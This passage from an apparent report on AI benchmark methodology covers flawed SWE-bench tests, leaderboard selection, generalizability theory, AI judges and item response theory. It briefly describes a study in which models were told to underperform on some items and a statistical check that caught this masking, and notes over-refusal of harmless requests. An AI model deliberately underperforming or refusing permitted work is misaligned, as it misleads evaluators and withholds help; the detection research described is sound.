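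Coding benchmarks can use more realistic tasks, but their automatic tests may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this benchmark of 500 software problems, which appeared in several experiments above. OpenAI had put the set together in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate problem. For the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

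In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed because the tests also covered the other two.

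The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were only those a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, perhaps partly because models were running out of problems they could fairly solve.

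Because the auditors started from failures, they were also unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests so weak that wrong solutions pass. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions, which suggests that an audit for this fault would have found many cases.

An unfair test can fail a capable model that works from the problem description but pass one that has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of the original fix for some problems,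 in places word for word.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents flagged 27.4% as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

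The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. On the broken tasks, the model may have passed weak tests with incomplete work, guessed what the hidden tests required, or reproduced the original code from its training data, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

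### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also raise a published score without changing the benchmark, by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

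Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions before a release. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest-rated one would usually get too high a rating by luck, an advantage that a company testing a single version doesn't have.

To test how much chance matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One received a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the result doesn't show a real difference. But even without a real difference, a developer who published only the higher rating would have moved up the leaderboard by luck.

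The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives conflicting results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain depends on how widely the versions' ratings vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high.

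Arena also pointed out that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. Luck in the first set of votes doesn't carry over to the next, so new votes help for the same reason as running the first model again on the filtered items. If a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, Arena therefore planned to label the model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after its release.

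New votes won't remove a lead that comes from real differences between the versions. Arena sees no harm in this, since it wants to help developers find their best model. But the best version on Arena may be the one that suits the people who vote there. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can get better at Arena's kind of question without becoming much better in general.

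Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own site. Singh and colleagues say Arena let only a few companies test models privately and didn't disclose it, while Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and any developer could take part.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the rating of every version tested and to limit how many versions a developer can test. Arena replied that it publishes only the rating of the version the developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it doesn't address the fact that a company can test dozens of versions and release the one that did best. Publishing the discarded ratings would also help readers judge the released version. If a company's 27 versions range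 from 1,200 to 1,300, the one at 1,300 looks less impressive than it would alone.

### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has also studied why they have driven progress anyway. One possible reason is that developers often need to know only which of two models is better, and a flawed benchmark can still rank them correctly.

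Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible for every model. Model A solves 300 of the others and Model B solves 250, so they score 60% and 50%. Without the impossible tasks, they would score 72% and 60%. The impossible tasks make both scores too low but don't change which model ranks higher.

The First Exam's ranking is similarly robust. Requiring 16 right answers in 16 tries instead of one in a single try cuts scores by 5 to 50 points, but apart from one tie, only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models change places. Kelly and colleagues also recalculated the strict scores with refusals, unfinished replies and software errors counted as correct, and only three neighbouring pairs changed places. But all these rankings use the same questions, so they can't show whether different simple questions would put the models in the same order.

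A ranking is much less reliable when the flaw affects some models more than others. The two equal models in the filtering example scored 0% and 39% only because the benchmark's maker had used one of them to choose the questions. A model that has memorized the solutions to 50 coding problems can rank above a better model that was not trained on them. Before relying on a ranking, a reader should check whether the benchmark's maker used any of the models to choose the questions, whether some models are more likely to have trained on the answers, and how many versions each developer tested.

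## Estimating how much of a score comes from the test conditions

To decide how far to trust a ranking, an evaluator needs to know how much of the difference between scores would remain if the prompt, scaffold or judge changed. An experiment that swaps one scaffold for another measures only the effect of that swap. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, uses data from such experiments to estimate how much scores vary across all the conditions an evaluator might reasonably have chosen.

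The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book. They pointed out that people who base a decision on a test score rarely care about the particular questions, examiner or day. These people want to know the average score over all the conditions they would accept, which Cronbach and his colleagues called the *universe score*.

Shavelson and Webb (1981) give an example from psychiatry in *Generalizability Theory*. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Researchers worked out how much each source contributed to the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean). Differences between survivors contributed 1.84. The raters' disagreements about which survivors were more anxious contributed only 0.27, but the interviewers' different impressions of the same survivors contributed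 1.82. Another 1.58 had no identified source.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a score was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. Hiring more raters without adding interviewers would have been a poor use of money, because even an unlimited number of raters could not have raised the reliability above 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82), or 0.50.

### Dividing a score into its sources

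An AI evaluator can do the same by running several models on the same items under several protocols. Here the protocol means everything except the model and the items, which have their own term in the equation. The mark that model *m* gets on item *i* under protocol *p* is

$$X_{mip} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{ip} + \nu_{mip}$$

The average of all the marks is μ. The next three terms are how far the model, the item and the protocol each raise or lower the mark. The terms with two-letter subscripts are interactions. For example, ν_mp is how much better or worse the model does under this protocol than its average and the protocol's average would predict. The last term covers everything else, including chance.

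In the earlier example, Model A scored 60% in Scaffold 1 and 50% in Scaffold 2, while Model B scored 45% and 65%. Both models average 55%, so neither is better overall, and their ranking depends entirely on the scaffold. The mean of all four scores is also 55%, and Scaffold 1 averages 52.5%, which is 2.5 points lower. Model A's 60% in Scaffold 1 is therefore the overall mean of 55, plus 0 for the model, minus 2.5 for the scaffold, plus 7.5 for the interaction between the two.

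With more models, items and protocols, the evaluator can estimate the variance of each term, or its *variance component*. A protocol that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does a hard item that every model attempts. Only the interactions with the model can change the order. For a test that uses *n*ᵢ items under each of *n*ₚ protocols, they add up to the relative error:

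$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mip}}{n_i n_p}$$

The reliability of the ranking is then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \text{relative error}}$$

If G is close to 1, nearly all the variation between the models' scores would persist under other items and protocols of the same kind. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable test.

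### More items or more protocols

Suppose the model variance is 0.010, which means that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model-by-protocol variance is 0.005, the model-by-item variance is 0.20, and the last term is small enough to ignore. With 1,000 items and one protocol,

$$G = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + 0.20/1000 + 0.005/1} = \frac{0.010}{0.0152} \approx 0.66$$

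| Items | Protocols | Attempts by each model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 1,000, with 200 under each protocol | 5 | 1,000 | 0.89 |

Using ten times as many items barely raises G, because the number of items only divides the 0.20. With a single protocol, G can't exceed 0.010/0.015, or about 0.67, no matter how many items the evaluator adds. Using five protocols raises G to 0.89. As the last row shows, the evaluator can do this without running more items by splitting the 1,000 items into five groups and using a different protocol for each, as long as every model gets the same split.

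The same figures give the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores. Considering only the choice of items gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.0002), or 2 points. Including the choice of protocol raises it to √(2 × 0.0052), or about 10 points. A five-point lead that looks secure by the first estimate could easily reverse under another protocol.

G measures how reliably a test ranks models. A claim that a model solves at least 70% of problems also depends on how much the protocol raises or lowers every model's score. If that shift has a variance of 0.004 across protocols, the equivalent coefficient for the one-protocol test is about 0.010/0.0192, or 0.52. A test can therefore be reliable enough for choosing between models but too unreliable for deciding whether one of them has crossed a safety threshold.

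### Estimates for agents

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agent leaderboards. Across nine benchmarks, G for ranking the models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised G by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that use websites, G would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Ranking combinations of a model and a scaffold, instead of models alone, gave a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Similarly, in the worked example, a company that will only ever use one protocol can count the model-by-protocol variance as part of what it wants to know, and G becomes 0.015/0.0152, or 0.99. So a leaderboard can be an excellent guide to which product works best even when it is a poor guide to which model is best.

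In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) found that scaffolds mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among models and scaffolds that teams had tried in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 5% to 14%, and the pairing of the two for 4% to 5%. On SWE-bench, Bulut estimated a variance of 5.11 for the model and 0.31 for the pairing, so with enough tasks, G could reach 5.11/(5.11 + 0.31), or 0.94, in a single scaffold.

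One possible reason for the disagreement is the range of models. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover almost three years of submissions, from agents that solved 0.4% of the tasks to agents that solved 79.2%, and models that differ so much are easy to rank. In the worked example, if the models were closer in ability, with a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.010, G for the same one-protocol test would fall from 0.66 to 0.16. So a benchmark that reliably separates old models from new ones may not be able to rank the current best models.

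Leaderboards also make it hard to separate the effects of models and scaffolds. When Bulut analysed all 166 SWE-bench runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data couldn't show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for their scores. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, and may avoid combinations that work badly.

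*DeltaScience* (2026) reports that moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score on a benchmark of scientific problems by 11.0 points, about twice the gain from changing models within a scaffold. This is a single comparison between two scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much scaffolds affect scores in general.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on the total it refers to. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, nine times the scaffold's 0.3%. Both shares are small because success on a single attempt depends mostly on the task and on factors specific to that attempt, which largely average out over 642 tasks.

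All of these estimates are imprecise because researchers have tried so few scaffolds. Shavelson and Webb call unstable variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. In the part of the SWE-bench data where models and scaffolds overlap, Bulut's interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each of their nine benchmarks. Gringras got a G of 0.251 for safety tests, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

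### AI judges and the limit on items

When a test asks for essays or advice, evaluators often use another model as the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how many items and judges such a test needs. Nine AI judges gave marks from 0 to 5 to answers from 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. As with a single protocol, the reliability of a test with one judge has a ceiling:

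$$G_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between systems, and σ²ₛⱼ measures how much the judges disagree about which systems are better. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the ceiling was 0.600 with Anand's full panel, which included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798, just short of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items would take 25 judges like those in the full panel or five like the current ones. The other three question sets had ceilings above 0.8 with current judges, so a single judge can be enough for some tests.

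Changing the judges' instructions helped more than adding judges. When the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, marking scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same questions, and the number of judges required fell from 18 to three. In a smaller experiment, Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a mark. The ceiling was 0.986, probably because judges who disagree about what deserves a 4 can still agree about which answer is better. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to present each pair in both orders.

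Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, tested a cheap way to use several judges. They had five models answer MT-Bench's questions and judge one another's answers and their own. In MT-Bench's usual set-up, with one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, although the full panel ranked it last.

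Zhu and colleagues then rotated the judges so each marked an equal share of the answers. With five judgements per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the winner 51% of the time, while the rotating judges did so 20% of the time. Rotation cancels the judges' average differences in strictness, but not a bias they all share.

An evaluator who has used only one judge can't estimate from the results how much that judge affected the scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a standard reliability coefficient of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for verdicts known to contain no errors. The coefficient mainly reflected the answers and the marking criteria, and showed almost nothing about the judge's accuracy.

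### Standard errors that leave out the protocol

Most published margins of error cover only the choice of test items or the variation between repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes reporting *total evaluation error*, which also includes error from the choice of prompts, judges and settings. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the full errors were about two to three times as large.

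The safety application used three AI judges to assess 141 replies on AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models give harmful replies. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and their disagreements about particular replies added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Most replies were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline ones. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

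On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, questions contributed about 80% of the variance and prompts only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. These shares depend on the size of the test, which had 200 questions. With 2,000 questions, the variance from questions would shrink, so the prompts' share could exceed 10% even though their wording would affect scores no more than before.

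Collecting more data can make uncertainty intervals less reliable if the evaluator ignores how the protocol affects the score. Messing simulated evaluations of Chatbot Arena matches, each using one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, intervals that should have contained the average result across all the judges and prompts 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result for one judge and prompt.

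The extra uncertainty matters most when comparing models with similar scores. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16. This is compatible with Bulut's finding that the model explains most of the variance on the same benchmark, because neighbouring models differ much less than the best and worst do.

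### A benchmark and the questions it stands for

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*).

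Suppose a model always solves the same 60 of 100 problems and always fails the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy still has the standard error of about 4.9 points calculated earlier for a 100-problem test.

NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can use benchmark accuracy to check whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set of problems, but a buyer whose staff will ask other questions needs generalized accuracy.

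The report's statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. They were more consistent on each question in the penguin task than in the fallacy task, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator adding more runs would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeated attempts on the fallacy task.

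Generalized accuracy is only meaningful if the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the wider set. Bean and colleagues found that benchmark makers rarely choose questions at random, so few benchmarks meet this condition. If the makers kept only questions that certain models failed, the interval describes performance on other questions that would pass the same filter, and a narrow interval doesn't make the result more relevant to ordinary questions.

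### Whether the protocols measure the same ability

Evaluators who average over prompts or scaffolds have to decide which ones belong to the set, and generalizability theory leaves that decision to them. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of a researcher who tests writing and accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as raters. Another researcher might want high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a reliability figure for one set of raters may not hold for the other.

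Messing's MMLU result shows how much can depend on this choice. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off for length. Messing excluded it because the prompts had to specify the same answer format. Including it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

The exclusion is reasonable if the test is about academic knowledge, since we can't learn much about what a model knows from a reply that stops too early. But it leaves only prompts that are alike in several important ways, which makes a low figure more likely. The 2.7% is evidence that small changes of wording had little effect on the models Messing tested, not that prompts in general have little effect on MMLU scores.

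Researchers disagree about which prompts count as versions of the same test. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, treat a plain prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents as samples from a single set. Messing warns that switching to step-by-step reasoning may change what the test measures and recommends analysing it separately. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests that two experts check whether the prompts are equivalent before anyone collects data. This is sensible, but it relies on the experts' judgement of what the ability is.

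Scores alone can't show whether two protocols measure the same ability. Protocols that measure different abilities may still rank models in the same order, as a history test and an arithmetic test could if larger models are better at both. If the rankings differ, the protocols may measure different abilities, or one of them may have a fault. A variance analysis would include Claude Sonnet 4.5's jump from 0 to 60 on the score-keeping test in the model-by-protocol interaction, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right.

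High agreement can also come from a shared bias. Kishore demonstrated this with simulated marks for 120 written requests by learners of English. The simulated AI raters all favoured longer answers, but the human raters didn't. With four prompts and three AI models as raters, G was 0.93, and the AI marks passed the usual checks of agreement with the human marks. Kishore detected the bias only by testing whether the gap between AI and human marks grew with the length of the answer.

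In the equation, a bias that every protocol shares counts as variance between the things being scored, so it can raise G. Anand found a gap between reliability and accuracy in real data too. On a set of expert-rated summaries, using more items and judges raised G from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation between the judges' ranking and the experts' rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### The average protocol and the best one

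Even if all the protocols measure the same ability, an average over them may not be what the evaluator needs. That average, the universe score, is appropriate when capability means expected success, but an official worried about cyberattacks needs to know the model's best result. More runs make the estimate of the average more precise without moving it closer to that best result.

The model-by-protocol variance indicates roughly how far a model's best result is likely to be above its average. In the worked example, its standard deviation is about 7 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a model's best result from five protocols will be about 8 points above its average, and its best from 20 will be about 13 points above. Messing uses this kind of calculation to estimate how much a developer could gain by trying many versions or settings and publishing the best result. Someone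 trying to elicit an ability may be seeking that same gain.

A gain is real if it persists on new items. With 1,000 items, luck in the choice of items adds a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so a protocol that leads by 8 points would probably keep most of its lead on new items. With 20 items, the standard deviation would be 10 points, and much of the lead could disappear.

As the evaluator tries more protocols, the average score stabilizes, while the best score can keep rising. A large model-by-protocol variance suggests that searching for a better protocol for each model is worthwhile. A small variance shows only that protocols similar to those already tried are unlikely to help much. An attacker might still get a higher score with a scaffold unlike any the evaluator tried.

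## Inferring underlying abilities from many benchmarks

Generalizability theory can show that a difference between models' scores is reliable, but not what explains it. A model may lead on a reasoning benchmark because it reasons better, knows more facts, or is better at multiple-choice questions. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing scores on many tests and inferring a *latent ability*, an unobserved quantity that would account for the pattern of scores.

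### Two subjects and two formats

Two tests can agree because they measure the same ability or because they measure in the same way. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well, and better than tests of different traits, even those that share a method.

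Psychological tests often fail the last requirement. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each in a version with verbal questions and a version with pictures:

| What the two tests share | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.63 and 0.64 | 0.635 |
| Subject only | 0.61 and 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.49 and 0.45 | 0.47 |

Sharing a subject adds 0.09 to the correlation between two tests, and sharing a format adds 0.165, compared with sharing neither. A person's score on verbal mechanical questions is a slightly better guide to their score on verbal electrical questions than to their score on mechanical questions with pictures.

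We can turn these figures into rough shares of the consistent variation by dividing by the tests' average reliability, which is 0.77. Reliability is the correlation we would expect between two versions of the same test. This attributes about 61% of the consistent variation to whatever all four tests have in common, 21% to format and 12% to subject. These shares are close to an estimate by the psychologist Philip Vernon that Campbell and Fiske quote.

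The 61% is the hardest to interpret. It could reflect workshop experience, which would help with both subjects. It could also reflect the multiple-choice format, or how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret this general factor without adding methods and traits that differed more.

### AI benchmarks that share a format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied similar reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the models and four because their results depended too much on formatting. They then compared how the models ranked on the other 48.

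Researchers tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. The benchmarks covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and used three formats: multiple choice, free answers that software matches to a key, and free answers that an AI judge marks. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two, AI-judged and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

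Tests of bias showed a similar pattern. On BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, model rankings on the gender questions and the race questions were more alike than rankings on gender questions from different benchmarks. Good results on both parts of BBQ are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Unlike the mechanical and electrical tests, these benchmarks were not designed as a matched set. Two benchmarks with the same format may also be similar in difficulty or subject, and the analysis could attribute some of that similarity to format. A cleaner experiment would put the same reasoning and knowledge questions into several formats and give every version to the same models.

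Desai and colleagues also found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks of the same concept correlated with each other. The analysis didn't control for differences in the models' general ability, so this could mean that both kinds measure one ability, or only that some models are better at both.

The method can detect a real difference between what two kinds of test measure. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that reject harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests reward. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, as the designers of the over-refusal tests would have expected.

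### How item response theory estimates ability

Correlations between whole benchmarks ignore differences between their questions. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, works with the individual answers. In a common version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

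Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of −1 has a probability of 27%. If the discrimination were 3, the probabilities would be 95% and 5%, so we would learn much more from one answer about which model was better.

The software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain a table of right and wrong answers, so nobody has to say in advance which items are hard. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers often set the average ability in their sample to 0. A model with an ability of 1.5 is then above that average, but the number doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of skill.

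The estimates need many models. If an item happens to separate the tested models perfectly, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite, and this is more likely in a small sample. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, randomly split their sample of up to 192 models in half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, the items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination. When they added a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely, the items kept 68%.

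A fitted statistical model can also help detect some kinds of masking. An AI model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be unusually cautious on some items in a benchmark. A check for improbable patterns caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models.

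The check is much less useful when something lowers performance on every item, because the result can look like an ordinary model with lower ability. For example, if a bad prompt makes a model do uniformly worse, item response theory will probably give it a low θ, and that estimate may fit the answers well. The researchers needed an earlier estimate of the model's ability to detect this kind of change.

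### Safety tests that also measure reasoning

An item may require more than one ability. With two abilities, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d))}$$

where *d* makes the item harder or easier overall, and each *a* is the weight of one ability. Suppose a question about stereotypes gives reasoning a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 0.5, and *d* is 1. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety of 0 succeeds 73% of the time. If the two values are the other way round, it succeeds 38% of the time. A benchmark full of such questions would rank the first model as safer, although the second has the higher value for safety.

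*BenchMIRT*, released by the non-profit research institute Ai2 in September 2026, uses this approach. Ai2 analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety, but Ai2 didn't give the software these labels. The software found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In their example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing that the question gives no evidence.

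WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. In Ai2's safety tests, a model does well on WMDP if it refuses or is unable to provide the dangerous knowledge. A weak model can therefore get a good safety score through ignorance, which is mimicry if the score is supposed to show that a model would withhold what it knows.

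A single benchmark can also measure several things. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, includes requests for phishing emails and for copyrighted song lyrics. Ai2 found that the copyright questions were much less related to the safety dimension than the others were. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also found that one dimension couldn't explain HarmBench results, but its exploratory analysis couldn't establish what the extra dimensions were. The software only finds groups of items on which models succeed or fail together, so a researcher has to read the items and decide what to call each group.

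### Factor models and the size of a model

*Factor analysis* looks for latent abilities in whole test scores instead of individual answers. With two factors, a model's score on benchmark *i* is

$$x_i = L_{i1} f_1 + L_{i2} f_2 + e_i$$

The factors *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's latent abilities, and the loadings *L* are their weights in the benchmark score. The error *e*ᵢ covers anything specific to that benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. If a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, a model that is one standard deviation above average on both factors should score 1.1 standard deviations above average.

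When researchers apply factor analysis to language models' benchmark scores, they often find one large factor that affects nearly every test. Ilić and Gignac, for example, found one across 591 models and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, since larger models tend to do better on almost everything.

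Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models, using their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. An ordinary factor model produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Kearns then changed the factor model to use the number of parameters to help predict the latent abilities, and to connect abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The resulting *structured capabilities model* replaced the dominant factor with three that explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

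The evidence for Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was illusory is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about model size, and its three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up mostly because of the curve rather than model size.

A factor can also correlate with model size without measuring only size. Size accounted for about 47% of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor and 25% in Ilić and Gignac's. Data and training methods could explain much of the rest. Even if size explained all the variation, larger models might still have more of some general ability.

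Kearns's second experiment compared how accurately different methods predicted benchmark scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the remaining task to estimate how that task depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The rival methods were a scaling law based only on the number of parameters and an *observational scaling law*, which compresses the benchmark scores into a few numbers and doesn't account for errors specific to one test.

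| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters only | 3.561 |

Using other test scores was clearly better than using size alone. The structured model had a lower error than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, working out when someone was free to do something.

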